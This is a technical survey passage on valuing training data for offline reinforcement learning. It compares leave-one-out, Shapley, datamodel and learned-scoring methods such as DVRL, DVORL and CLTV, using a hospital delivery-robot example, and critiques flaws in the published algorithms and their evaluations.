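Ghorbani and Zou justify this formula by three properties they think a fair valuation should have. A piece that never changes the utility gets zero. Two pieces that make the same difference to every subset get the same value. If the utility is the sum of two scores, a piece's value is the sum of its values under each. Only the Shapley formula has all three, up to a constant factor, and with the factor $1/n$ the values add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. Fairness matters here because Ghorbani and Zou wanted to pay people, such as patients, for the data they supply, which is a different problem from choosing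 what to delete.

An exact calculation would require training a model on each of the $2^n$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples and cut each one short once further additions barely change the utility. In their classification tests, mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest values, and removing low-value patient records improved cancer prediction.

### An example with three trajectories

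Suppose A and B are copies of the same careful delivery and C is a fast trip through the waiting room. The utility is the robot's success rate, which is zero without training data.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| C alone | 0.2 |
| C with A or B | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

Deleting either A or B from the full log changes nothing, because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. The value of C is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

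A trajectory's Shapley value is the average of what it contributes across the six orders in which the three trajectories can be added. A comes first in two orders and contributes 0.6 each time. In one order it comes after C but before B, and contributes 0.7. In the other three it comes after B and contributes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.9/6, or about 0.317, and B's is the same. C contributes 0.2 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.3 in the other four, so its value is about 0.267.

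The leave-one-out values correctly give the effect of deleting exactly one trajectory. They are misleading as a reason to delete every trajectory with a value of zero, because this removes both A and B and the success rate falls to 0.2. Once A is deleted, B's leave-one-out value rises to 0.7, so the values must be recomputed after every deletion. The Shapley values correctly show that A and B are useful, but deleting the trajectory with the lowest Shapley value removes C and lowers the success rate by 0.3, while deleting A instead would not have lowered it at all.

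Trajectories that are useful only together cause the opposite problem. Suppose an algorithm has to stitch a trip from the pharmacy to the lift onto a trip from the lift to the ward, and can't deliver anything with only one of them. If the utility is 1 with both trips and 0 otherwise, each trip has a leave-one-out value of 1, so the values add up to twice the total utility. The Shapley value of each trip is 0.5.

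### Why policies are harder to value than classifiers

The steps in a trajectory depend on each other, unlike the separate pictures an image classifier learns from. A transition in which the robot brakes makes little sense without the approach that led to it. Bootstrapping also links different trajectories, so deleting the log's only near-collision at the swing door can raise the value estimates of states that the robot visited on other days.

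The unit of valuation, whether a single transition or a whole trajectory, therefore matters. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) weighted single transitions by exact safety values, taken from the simulator's own costs, before cloning them. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, the resulting policies had costs as high as 235 and 169, against a budget of 20. Policies cloned from whole trajectories that met the budget had average costs of 3 and 6. Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes several steps in a row, which weighting by transition breaks up. On one navigation task, however, five of eleven transition-level settings met the budget.

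A whole trajectory can also be too coarse a unit. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, so they trace decisions to segments instead. Segments may be better suited to explaining decisions than to selecting training data. When Haroon and Fleming cloned only the segments labelled safe, the policy was safe on two of fifteen tasks, compared with twelve for whole trajectories.

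The utility is also hard to measure. Developers can score a classifier on a fixed test set in seconds, but reinforcement learning has no such set, as *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) points out. *CUPID* (2025) describes a mismatch for cloned policies, which are trained to predict single actions, but whose success depends on many actions in a row. The hospital would have to run every policy on its patients or rely on an off-policy estimate from the log.

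Retraining is also slow. If one training run takes an hour, leaving out each of the 14,600 trajectories in turn takes twenty months. The results are noisy too. If leaving out a trajectory changes a success rate of 0.9 by 0.001, the hospital would have to test each policy on 180,000 deliveries just to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.001. At forty deliveries a day, that would take more than twelve years. Training also adds randomness. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the leave-one-out effects of only 50 examples on a small language model, because it repeated every deletion with 50 random seeds.

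Influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of deleting data without retraining, but their estimates only partly agree with the results of retraining. *RL-IF* (2026) compared three gradient-based scores with the effects measured in 256 retraining runs on FrozenLake, a tiny grid game in which the policy learns online. The average correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.69.

### How the utility changes the values

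In the example above, only success counted. Now suppose that policies trained on A, B or both never violate the safety rule, that a policy trained on C alone violates it on half of its trips, and that a policy trained on C together with A, B or both violates it on a fifth of its trips. If the utility is minus the violation rate, the values are quite different.

| Trajectory | Leave-one-out, success | Shapley, success | Leave-one-out, safety | Shapley, safety |
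|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.267 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Under both methods, C has a positive value for success rate and a negative value for safety. If the reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, the success rate is the average return, so C raises the return while making the policy less safe. A and B have a small positive safety value only because they dilute C.

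A hospital that cares about both can combine the two utilities, with weight $\nu$ on success and $1-\nu$ on safety. Because Shapley values are additive, C is then worth $0.267\nu - 0.3(1-\nu)$, which is positive only if $\nu$ exceeds about 0.53. If the hospital instead sets a fixed limit, accepting violations on at most 10% of trips, and the utility is 1 for a policy that meets the limit and 0 for one that doesn't, C has a value of −1. A and B have a value of 0, because adding them never brings a policy trained on C within the limit.

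Rankings can change a great deal even between utilities that seem similar. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values for eight public classification datasets, first with accuracy as the utility and then with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where examples that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other.

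Haroon and Fleming provide indirect evidence about policies. They ranked trajectories without retraining, then trained policies to imitate the selected ones on fifteen tasks from the DSRL benchmark. Selecting by high return gave an unsafe policy on all fifteen tasks, and random selection did so on fourteen. Selecting by a safety score learned from comparisons of short clips gave a safe policy on twelve. Selecting by low return cannot replace this score, because it gave a safe policy on only eight tasks and failed badly on four of the five with a speed limit, even though the selected trajectories had low costs.

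### Shapley values on reinforcement learning data

Researchers have applied Shapley values to policies mainly where there is very little data. In *Action Shapley*, Ghosh and Dutta (2026) valued the data behind a world model, a learned simulator in which a policy trains. Each of their five tasks had 5 to 15 pieces of data, and each piece was a day of measurements from one setting of a computer system. The utility was the policy's cumulative reward. To save computation, they started with large subsets, worked down and stopped at the size where the policy first failed to reach its goal. They then compared the subsets one piece larger than that and trained on the one with the highest average value.

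In the data-centre cooling task, training on the six pieces of data with the highest values gave a reward of −119, compared with −205 for all twelve and −211 for the six with the lowest values. Only 9 of 250 random selections of six did better. The advantage was smaller on the other tasks. In database tuning, 31 of 100 random selections beat the chosen one. Database tuning is also the only one of the five tasks for which Ghosh and Dutta do not report a clear gain over training on all the data. It had only ten possible selections, so trying them all would have been simpler.

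Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, valued 50 trajectories from a simple control problem with one position and one velocity. They expected trajectories that explore more directions of motion to be worth more, because these carry more information about the system. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the correlation between this information and the Shapley value was −0.38. Rescaling the states to stabilise the updates changed it to +0.29. They explain the negative correlation by arguing that less informative trajectories produce noisier updates, which help plain REINFORCE escape from poor solutions. Ghosh and Dutta got almost the same values from two learning algorithms, but these shared a world model and a rule for updating actions.

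Li and colleagues also deleted the fifth of the trajectories with the lowest values and retrained.

| Training data | Final return |
|---|---|
| All trajectories | −16,412 |
| Random fifth removed | about −37,000 |
| Lowest leave-one-out values removed | −49,236 |
| Lowest Shapley values removed | −222,496 |

Both valuations did worse than random deletion. Li and colleagues attribute the Shapley result to averaging over subsets of all sizes, when a person pruning a log only needs to know the effect of removing data from the full set or close to it. That doesn't explain the leave-one-out result, which is likely due in part to the fact that the effects of ten single deletions need not add up to the effect of deleting ten trajectories together, as with A and B. The Shapley estimates were also rough, since four fifths of the evaluations used a single update in place of full training. Even so,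 the lowest Shapley values did correspond to the worst data. Training on the 30% with the lowest values was unstable and ended near −200,000, compared with −58,840 for a random 30%. The top 30% reached −78,169, which was also worse than the random 30%.

Shapley estimates can also guide which data an algorithm keeps while it learns. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives each time step in a stored trajectory a priority based on its Shapley estimate, and evicts the trajectory with the lowest total priority when storage is full. The formula squares the estimates, so a step with a large negative value ranks as high as one with an equally large positive value. This ranking is sensible for deciding which steps deserve attention, but it would be a poor filter for harmful data.

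### Removing clusters and retraining

Deleting similar trajectories together reduces the number of retraining runs, and it avoids the problem of duplicates that hide each other's effect. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, used this idea to trace a policy's decisions to its training data. Their method has five steps:

1. A sequence model, such as a Decision Transformer, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
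2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar lists.
3. A further calculation summarises the whole log, and the log without each cluster, as one list each.
4. The same learning algorithm trains a new policy on each reduced log.
5. For a given state, the method finds the new policies whose actions differ most from the original policy's action. If several tie, it picks the one whose reduced log is closest to the full log, and attributes the decision to the missing cluster.

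They tested it on a small grid world, the submarine game Seaquest and HalfCheetah. For Seaquest, they cut 717 trajectories into pieces of 30 steps. These pieces formed eight clusters, so they needed only eight extra policies. The next table gives the policy's own estimate of its value at the start of a game and the share of decisions attributed to each of four clusters.

| Cluster removed | Estimated value | Decisions attributed to it |
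|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – |
| 0 | 50.9 | 11% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 5 (the submarine bursts) | 87.3 | 31% |
| 7 (fighting at the surface) | 89.2 | 26% |

Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy matches or exceeds all the others, but removing cluster 5 or 7 raised the estimated value, as did removing any of three of the ten clusters on HalfCheetah. These clusters would have negative leave-one-out values. However, the estimates come from value functions rather than rollouts, and the algorithm was a version of SAC, an online method without pessimism, so a higher estimate may just be a larger extrapolation error. With BCQ, removing cluster 5 or 7 lowered the estimate.

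The attributions are also odd, because the cluster with the largest effect on the estimated value accounts for only 3% of decisions. The tie-break probably explains this. Removing any one cluster changed the action in about nine states out of ten, though removing a random group of the same size might have done the same. Ties were therefore common, and each cluster's share of decisions mostly depends on how close the log without it was to the full log. That distance doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it is unsurprising that the attributions under BCQ looked similar.

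Some individual attributions are still informative. In the grid world, the method attributed one of the agent's moves to a trajectory that ended in lava, so a recorded failure can affect what a policy does elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the results and found that the claim that values are lower after removal only partly held. They could not support the claim that people correctly identify the responsible trajectories, which rested on a study with ten participants.

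### Predicting performance from the choice of data

A datamodel is a formula that predicts how well a model would perform after training on any given subset, without training it. The usual version is linear and gives each piece of data a score $\theta_i$:

$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i.$$

Researchers find the scores by training many models on random subsets, measuring each model's performance and fitting the formula by least squares. Each run provides information about all the pieces, whereas a leave-one-out run provides information about only one. *Datamodels* (2022) averaged the outputs of 100 image classifiers trained on each new random subset to reduce noise, and found that linear formulas predicted these averages almost perfectly.

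A linear formula can't represent duplicates, though. Fitted to all eight subsets of A, B and C, with success as the utility, it gives A and B about 0.39 each and C about 0.34. It predicts a success rate of 0.78 for A and B together and 0.73 for A and C. The true rates are 0.6 and 0.9, so someone using the formula to choose two trajectories would pick the wrong pair. A formula that predicts well on random subsets can still make this mistake, because a selection of the highest-scoring data is far from random.

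*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) adapts datamodels to robots that learn by behaviour cloning. It aims to identify which data from a large collection of other tasks will help a robot learn a new task that has only a few demonstrations. It replaces rollouts with a proxy, the policy's error in predicting the actions in held-out demonstrations of the new task. For large policies, it also replaces the many training runs with a gradient calculated through the training process, which shows how the proxy would change if each example were weighted slightly more or less.

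Dass and colleagues checked the proxy on a simulated task in which a robot arm moves an object past a wall. Data selected using the proxy was nearly as good as data selected using real rollouts, and the gradient method reduced performance only a little further. Policies trained on the selected tenth of the data succeeded seven times as often as a policy trained on all of it. Dass and colleagues acknowledge that prediction error is often a noisy guide to performance in robotics. It can be badly misleading, as with Park and colleagues' two clones, which had nearly equal errors but very different results in the maze.

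DataMIL improved performance by 10% over the best methods that select data by similarity across 50 simulated tasks, where it chose from a mixture of expert demonstrations and clumsy exploration. It also had the highest average on ten longer tasks, for which it chose from 4,500 human demonstrations. For a real robot called Tiago, it selected useful data from a collection that contained no Tiago recordings. The data with the highest and lowest scores often looked alike and came from the same robot or dataset. Dass and colleagues suggest that this is because similar states were paired with different actions. If so, a person inspecting the recordings could easily miss the harmful ones.

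Scores for single examples were noisy because each example appears only a few times in training. Dass and colleagues therefore scored groups of steps in medium-sized collections and whole trajectories in the largest one. Even with the gradient method, computing the scores takes several times as much computation as training a policy on all the data.

DataMIL reports task success, not safety violations. For safety, the proxy could be the policy's error on held-out demonstrations that a safety officer has approved. But this error is averaged over all steps, so a policy that makes one dangerous move in a thousand could score almost as well as one that makes none.

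## Learned scores for transitions and trajectories

Retraining measures what particular pieces of data contribute, but the result for one trajectory does not carry over to a similar one. *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) introduced DVRL, which instead trains a second neural network to score the data. This network takes an example as input and outputs a value, so it can also score examples that were not in its training data. DVRL is for ordinary prediction tasks such as classifying images, and two later methods adapt it to logs of transitions.

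### DVRL: learning which examples to keep

DVRL's scoring network gives each training example a probability $w_i$ of being kept. In each round, the method draws a batch of 2,000 examples and randomly keeps ($s_i = 1$) or drops ($s_i = 0$) each one according to its probability. It trains the predictor for 200 steps on the examples it kept, then measures the predictor's loss on a small, clean validation set. REINFORCE then adjusts the scoring network to make the same selection more likely if the loss is below the average of recent rounds, and less likely if it is above.

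A single round doesn't show which example caused a bad result, but over many rounds a mislabelled example appears more often in selections that perform badly, and its probability of being selected falls. Because the scoring network generalises, it also lowers the probability for similar examples.

Yoon and colleagues randomised a fifth of the labels in six datasets, and DVRL found the wrong labels more reliably than leave-one-out or Shapley values. DVRL also helped when the training and test data came from different sources. A classifier trained on one collection of handwritten digits recognised 31% of the digits in another. Shapley values raised this to 39% and DVRL to 47%. On 50,000 images, DVRL took less than 12 hours, including less than four hours of ordinary training. A validation set of 100 to 400 examples was usually enough.

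All of this depends on a feedback loop in which the scoring network selects the examples that train the predictor, and the predictor's loss determines how the scoring network is updated.

### DVORL: scoring transitions by likeness

Suppose the hospital replaces its delivery robot with a heavier one. It has a year of logs from the old robot but only a few hours from the new one, and it wants to know which old transitions are still useful. Abolfazli, Palmer and Kudenko (2022) address this situation in *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a method called DVORL. They call the large old log the source buffer and the small new one the target buffer.

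A transition has no correct label to compare a prediction with, so DVORL replaces the validation loss with a measure of likeness between source and target. The measure builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It cuts the source buffer into batches of 200 transitions.
2. The scoring network gives each transition in a batch a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the state, action, reward, next state and a flag for the end of an episode.
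3. The algorithm calculates a reward for the scoring network, $r = 1/D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{batch}} \,\|\, P_{\text{target}})$. The two distributions cover states, actions and next states, or, in a second version, states alone.
4. It subtracts a moving average of recent rewards from $r$.
5. It updates the network's parameters $\phi$ with a REINFORCE step, $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(B, w)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\bar r$ is the moving average and $B$ is the batch.
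6. After one pass through the source buffer, the network scores every transition again. The algorithm discards those with a weight below 0.1 and trains BCQ on the rest.

### The missing link between weight and reward

In step 3 of DVORL as printed, the algorithm calculates the reward from the whole batch, whatever weights the network has just assigned. Suppose a batch contains 100 transitions that suit the new robot and 100 that don't. The reward is the same whether the network gives the good ones 0.9 and the bad ones 0.1, does the opposite, or gives all of them 0.5. In DVRL, by contrast, a better selection leads to a better reward.

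A short calculation shows how much this matters. If the network keeps an example with probability $w$, the average of the term that REINFORCE multiplies by the reward is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{w} + (1-w)\cdot\frac{-1}{1-w} = 0.$$

A reward that depends on the selection moves this average away from zero by giving good selections more weight than bad ones. Otherwise the average stays at zero, and the network's parameters drift at random.

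DVORL, however, uses the weights themselves instead of randomly choosing which transitions to keep, and the paper does not explain what $\pi_\phi(B,w)$ means in that case. Whatever it means, all 200 transitions in a batch share one reward, so at best the network can learn from differences between batches. If the batches are random samples of the source buffer, those differences are mostly noise.

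The sign in step 5 also looks wrong. DVRL subtracts this term because it minimizes a loss, but DVORL maximizes a reward, so it should add the term. Either flaw may exist only in the printed algorithm, not in the code that produced the results.

### How well DVORL worked

Abolfazli and colleagues tested DVORL on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They trained a policy online for a million steps for each robot and physics setting, using DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They then recorded a million transitions from the finished policy for the source buffer and ten thousand for the target buffer. In two target settings per robot, they raised the torso parameter by 50% and friction by either 25% or 50% relative to the source. In a third, they left the physics unchanged.

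All the data therefore came from fully trained policies, so the experiments test whether DVORL can find relevant transitions among competent ones, but not whether it can recognise bad driving.

The version that compares only states had the highest return in all four altered settings. The version that also compares actions and next states had a lower return than CQL on the Hopper and TD3+BC on the Walker. This is surprising, because friction and mass change which next state follows an action, and only the full version can measure that directly. DVORL also beat plain BCQ on both robots when source and target were identical, although no transition was then less relevant than any other. Something besides relevance must have contributed, possibly tuning, since Abolfazli and colleagues searched for good settings for DVORL but used published defaults for its competitors.

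They report each method's best checkpoint, the saved version of the policy that earned the highest return at any point in training. An offline learner can't choose this checkpoint without running all of them in the real environment. The highest measured return is also partly luck. If a policy's true return is 80 at each of 100 checkpoints, and each measurement has a standard error of 10, the highest measurement will typically be about 105. This inflates every method's score, but it inflates an erratic method's score more. Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides the bad checkpoints that matter most for safety.

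To test the scores, Abolfazli and colleagues retrained BCQ after removing either high-value or low-value transitions. They used five thresholds from 0 to 0.4, on the Walker with the largest change in friction. Removing high-value transitions greatly reduced the return, while removing low-value ones did much less harm and sometimes helped. This is the best evidence that the scores are informative, despite the flaw in the printed algorithm. But it comes from one setting, with one fixed random seed for the evaluation environment, and again from the best checkpoints. The two kinds of removal can also leave different numbers of transitions at the same threshold, so part of the gap may reflect the amount of data.

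### CLTV: scoring the physics, then the trajectory

CLTV, a successor to DVORL introduced in *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (Abolfazli, Song and colleagues, 2025), does tie the reward to the weights. It first scores single transitions, a step called Transition Scoring, and then uses the scores to value whole trajectories.

Transition Scoring begins with two classifiers. One estimates from a state and action whether a transition comes from the source or the target. The other makes the same estimate but also receives the next state. The dynamics factor is the difference between their log-odds:

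$$\Delta = \log\frac{q(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{q(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')} - \log\frac{q(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{q(\text{source}\mid s,a)}.$$

If both classifiers are accurate, Bayes' rule implies that this equals $\log\big(P_{\text{target}}(s'|s,a)/P_{\text{source}}(s'|s,a)\big)$. It measures how much more likely the observed next state is under the target's physics than under the source's. The frequency of that state and action in each log cancels out.

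Suppose the old delivery robot brakes and stops within half a metre. The odds that the record comes from the new robot are 1 to 9, given only the state and the action. The new robot is heavier and rarely stops so quickly, so the odds fall to 1 to 99 once the next state is known. The dynamics factor is $-\log 11$, or about −2.4, because the outcome is 11 times less likely with the new robot.

The scoring network's reward for a batch is, before rescaling,

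$$r' = \delta \sum_j w_j \Delta_j + (1-\delta)\sum_j w_j.$$

The weights now appear in the reward. The second sum keeps the network from giving almost every transition a low weight. Abolfazli and colleagues set $\delta = 0.7$, so raising a transition's weight raises the reward if $0.7\Delta_j + 0.3 > 0$, or $\Delta_j$ is above about −0.43. A flexible enough network would therefore give a weight near 1 to any transition whose outcome is at least 65% as likely in the target as in the source, and a weight near 0 to the rest. The braking record, with $\Delta_j = -2.4$, would get a weight near 0.

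The paper gives two versions of the update, though, and only one works as intended. The equation in the text includes the gradient of the reward, which pushes each weight in the right direction. The printed algorithm keeps only the REINFORCE term. The reward in that algorithm depends on the weights but not on the coin flips drawn from them, so the average update is zero for the same reason as before.

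### Changed rewards

CLTV does not discard low-scoring transitions. It mixes the score into the reward of every source transition:

$$r_j \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,r_j + \lambda\, w_j, \qquad \lambda = 0.8.$$

Each step keeps only a fifth of its original reward and earns a bonus of up to 0.8. This can reverse the order of two trajectories. If every transition has a weight of 1, the return of the 120-second delivery rises from 80 to $0.2 \times 80 + 0.8 \times 120 = 112$, while that of the 90-second delivery falls from 110 to $0.2 \times 110 + 0.8 \times 90 = 94$. The slower delivery now ranks higher because it is longer, regardless of how carefully the robot drove. A robot that never arrived would earn 0.6 per second indefinitely.

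According to the printed algorithm, the target transitions keep their original rewards. The learner trains on both kinds of transition together. The same second of driving can therefore have a reward of −1 in one log and +0.6 in the other.

### What the trajectory value does with negative returns

The value of a source trajectory is a product of likeness and return:

$$v_i = \exp\!\big(-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{target}} \,\|\, \pi)\big)\cdot \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t.$$

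Here $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is a policy for the target, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and the divergence measures how much their actions differ in the trajectory's states. The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and is largest where the two policies agree. CLTV ranks the source trajectories by this value and trains on the top tenth plus all the target data. It repeats the ranking as $\pi$ changes, so Abolfazli and colleagues call it a curriculum.

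The product works as intended only when returns are positive. Suppose two deliveries each took 300 seconds, so each has a return of −100. In one, the policies nearly agree, with a divergence of 0.1. In the other, they differ greatly, with a divergence of 3. The values are

$$e^{-0.1}\times(-100) \approx -90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-3}\times(-100)\approx -5.$$

The second trajectory ranks higher because it is less like the target. Multiplying a negative return by a small factor raises it towards zero. Trajectories with positive returns still rank above both, so the reversal affects the selection only if fewer than a tenth of the source trajectories have positive returns.

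This can happen on standard benchmarks. Random actions on HalfCheetah earn about −280 over an episode of 1,000 steps, or −0.28 per step. The changed rewards mostly hide the problem, because $0.2 \times (-0.28) + 0.8w$ is positive whenever the average weight exceeds 0.07. But the sign of the return then depends on the bonus for each step, and a different $\lambda$ could bring the reversal back. Shifting all returns so that the lowest is zero would prevent the reversal.

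### Weighting trajectories by return alone

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, use a much simpler score that needs neither a target log nor a scoring network. They observe that most offline algorithms keep the learned policy close to the logged behaviour, so the few good trajectories have little influence when most of that behaviour is poor. Sampling good trajectories more often has the same effect as a better behaviour policy, and it works with any algorithm.

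Each trajectory's share of the sampling depends on its return $G_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(G_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(G_j/\alpha)}.$$

This distribution maximises the average return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. A small $\alpha$ puts almost all the weight on the best trajectory, and a large one weights all trajectories about equally. Hong and colleagues rescale the returns so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, and set $\alpha$ to 0.1 or 0.2. At 0.1, the best trajectory has $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of the worst.

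The rescaling makes the weights sensitive to outliers. If a log contains only careful deliveries with a return of 80 and fast ones with a return of 110, each fast delivery gets 22,000 times the weight of a careful one. Adding a single delivery with a return of −100 reduces that ratio to about 4.

Trajectories can also have high returns through luck. Those that start close to the ward, for example, will score well however the robot drives. Hong and colleagues therefore offer a second version that subtracts the expected return from the starting state. It does not correct for luck along the way, and they illustrate the remaining bias with a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.6, and another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Keeping only outcomes above 0.8 leaves only the 1s, so the second action seems to give 1 on average when it really gives 0.5.

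The same bias can hide danger. Suppose that one fast trip in 50 ends in a collision and a return of −100, and that the others earn 110. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the collision has 1/22,000 of the weight of a successful trip, so the learner draws it about once in a million samples of fast trips. Not imitating the collision is harmless in itself, but the other 49 trips consist of the same fast driving, and the weighted log contains almost no evidence that such driving can end in a collision. Hong and colleagues tested three simple control tasks in which a tenth of the actions were replaced at random, and weighting still gave higher returns than uniform sampling, but they did not measure costs.

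### Results on logs that are nine tenths poor

Abolfazli and colleagues tested CLTV on mixtures of D4RL logs, with 90% of transitions from a worse policy and 10% from a better one. They used three mixtures for each robot: random with medium, random with expert, and medium with expert. The table gives the sum of the three normalised scores, so expert level on all three would total 300.

| Robot and algorithm | No weighting | Return weighting | CLTV |
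|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, CQL | 95.55 | 120.97 | 238.18 |
| Ant, IQL | 283.91 | 267.58 | 283.93 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL | 64.23 | 79.51 | 114.38 |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 102.80 | 100.82 | 135.21 |
| Hopper, CQL | 117.30 | 100.86 | 190.71 |
| Hopper, IQL | 107.22 | 112.01 | 166.08 |
| Walker2d, CQL | 114.30 | 112.51 | 198.11 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 206.30 | 208.80 | 268.62 |

CLTV nearly doubled the score of the next best method on the four-legged Ant with CQL, but made no difference there with IQL. On the Ant, IQL without CLTV scored higher than CQL with CLTV, so switching from CQL to IQL would have helped more than valuing the data. In the other six comparisons, CLTV improved on the next best method by 28% to 73%.

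It is unclear which part of CLTV produced the improvement. In every mixture, both parts of the log came from the same simulated robot with the same physics. The true dynamics factor is therefore zero for every transition, and an ideal scorer would give all of them a weight near 1. The change in rewards would then be a constant bonus per step. Real classifiers make errors, particularly where random and expert behaviour hardly overlap, so the actual weights may well have differed. But the dynamics factor is meant to detect a change in physics, and these experiments cannot show that CLTV does this.

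CLTV is also given the good tenth of the log as target data, and always trains on all of it. It adds only a tenth of the remaining 90%, the source data, so if trajectories are equally long, the target data makes up $10/(10+9)$, or 53%, of the training data, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. None of the comparisons trains on the target data alone, or on the target data plus a random tenth of the source. Either would show how much the trajectory values contribute beyond this change in proportions.

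Hong and colleagues had tested the same kind of mixture, 10% expert and 90% random, and reported much better results for their own method. The next table compares their scores for behaviour cloning, multiplied by 100, with those that Abolfazli and colleagues report.

| Robot | Cloning, uniform | Cloning, return weighting | CQL, return weighting | CQL with CLTV | IQL with CLTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
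| Ant | 34 | 119 | 38.3 | 115.9 | 88.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 76 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| Hopper | 5 | 105 | 22.6 | 56.2 | 39.6 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 106 | 87.0 | 97.4 | 89.5 |

Cloning with return weights, in the third column, did better than CLTV on all four robots, and far better on HalfCheetah. The two papers used different programs and possibly different versions of the logs, so small gaps are weak evidence. Hong and colleagues also found that their weights brought CQL and IQL to about the level of training on expert data alone, while Abolfazli and colleagues saw little benefit from the same weights. Until someone explains this disagreement, return weighting, the simpler method, is the better first choice when the log contains complete trajectories with reliable returns.

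Return weighting has limits. With only 1% expert data, cloning on HalfCheetah scored 3 with the weights and 2 without. On ordinary D4RL logs, which contain more good trajectories, the weights made little difference to the offline algorithms on average. Abolfazli and colleagues also object that a trajectory with a low return may contain excellent steps, which receive too little weight when the whole trajectory shares a single weight.

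### Choosing a small subset

A subset of the log can also replace the whole log in training. In *Fewer May Be Better*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for trajectories whose combined gradients resemble the gradient of the full log, so that a learner trained on them should end up with nearly the same value function. Their method, ReDOR, adds one trajectory at a time. At each step, it picks the trajectory whose average gradient best matches the part of the full gradient not yet accounted for, then recalculates the weights of all the trajectories chosen so far. It stops when the remaining error is small.

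Bootstrapping complicates this, because the value function's training targets change as it learns, and so do the gradients. ReDOR uses the logged returns as fixed targets and selects data in several rounds, using value functions saved at different stages of training. Both changes affect performance, and on one log, selecting in a single round lowered it by more than 80%.

A perfect match would at best reproduce the result of training on the full log. To do better, Yang and colleagues also restrict the selection to data with high returns, so the subset no longer represents the full log. In a medium-sized D4RL maze with varied starting points and goals, IQL scored 70.0 when trained on the full log, 84.9 on the selected subset and 43.6 on a random subset of the same size. In the largest maze of this kind, the scores were 47.5, 52.0 and 16.0. Selection took only minutes, even for logs of millions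 of transitions.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the HalfCheetah data that ReDOR selected. The full log formed clusters that they identify with skills and events such as jumping, landing and falling. The subset included data from every cluster but put less emphasis on falling, which they suggest is one reason for the better performance. Leaving out falls is reasonable when they are harmless, but when falls injure people, it discards data that a model would need to learn to predict future harm.

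### Advantage weighting as a valuation

Some algorithms value transitions as they learn, without a separate scoring step. IQL weights each transition by $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage, and this weight is in effect a value for the transition. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups IQL with cloning only the best 10% of trajectories. That method values data more crudely, giving the best tenth a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

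The exponential form has a justification, which *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derives. Suppose one wants the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected advantage, minus a penalty of $1/\beta$ times its KL divergence from the behaviour policy $\mu$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log \pi = \log \mu + \beta A$ plus a constant for each state, and therefore

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \mu(a|s)\,\exp(\beta A(s,a)).$$

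Before normalisation, the weight is thus the factor by which the best policy of this kind would multiply the probability of the logged action. It has a clear meaning only for return, one value function and one choice of $\beta$.

Weighting each transition by $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage, can give a good step a high weight even if the rest of the trajectory is bad, which a single weight on the whole trajectory can't do. But it can also let a few transitions dominate. Suppose that in a batch of 256 transitions, 255 have an advantage of 0, and in the other the robot cuts a corner and saves three seconds, for an advantage of 3. With $\beta = 3$, that transition has a weight of $e^9$, or about 8,100, which is 97% of the batch's total. The update then almost entirely trains the policy to cut that corner. A value estimate that is three seconds too high would have the same effect even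 if cutting the corner saved no time.

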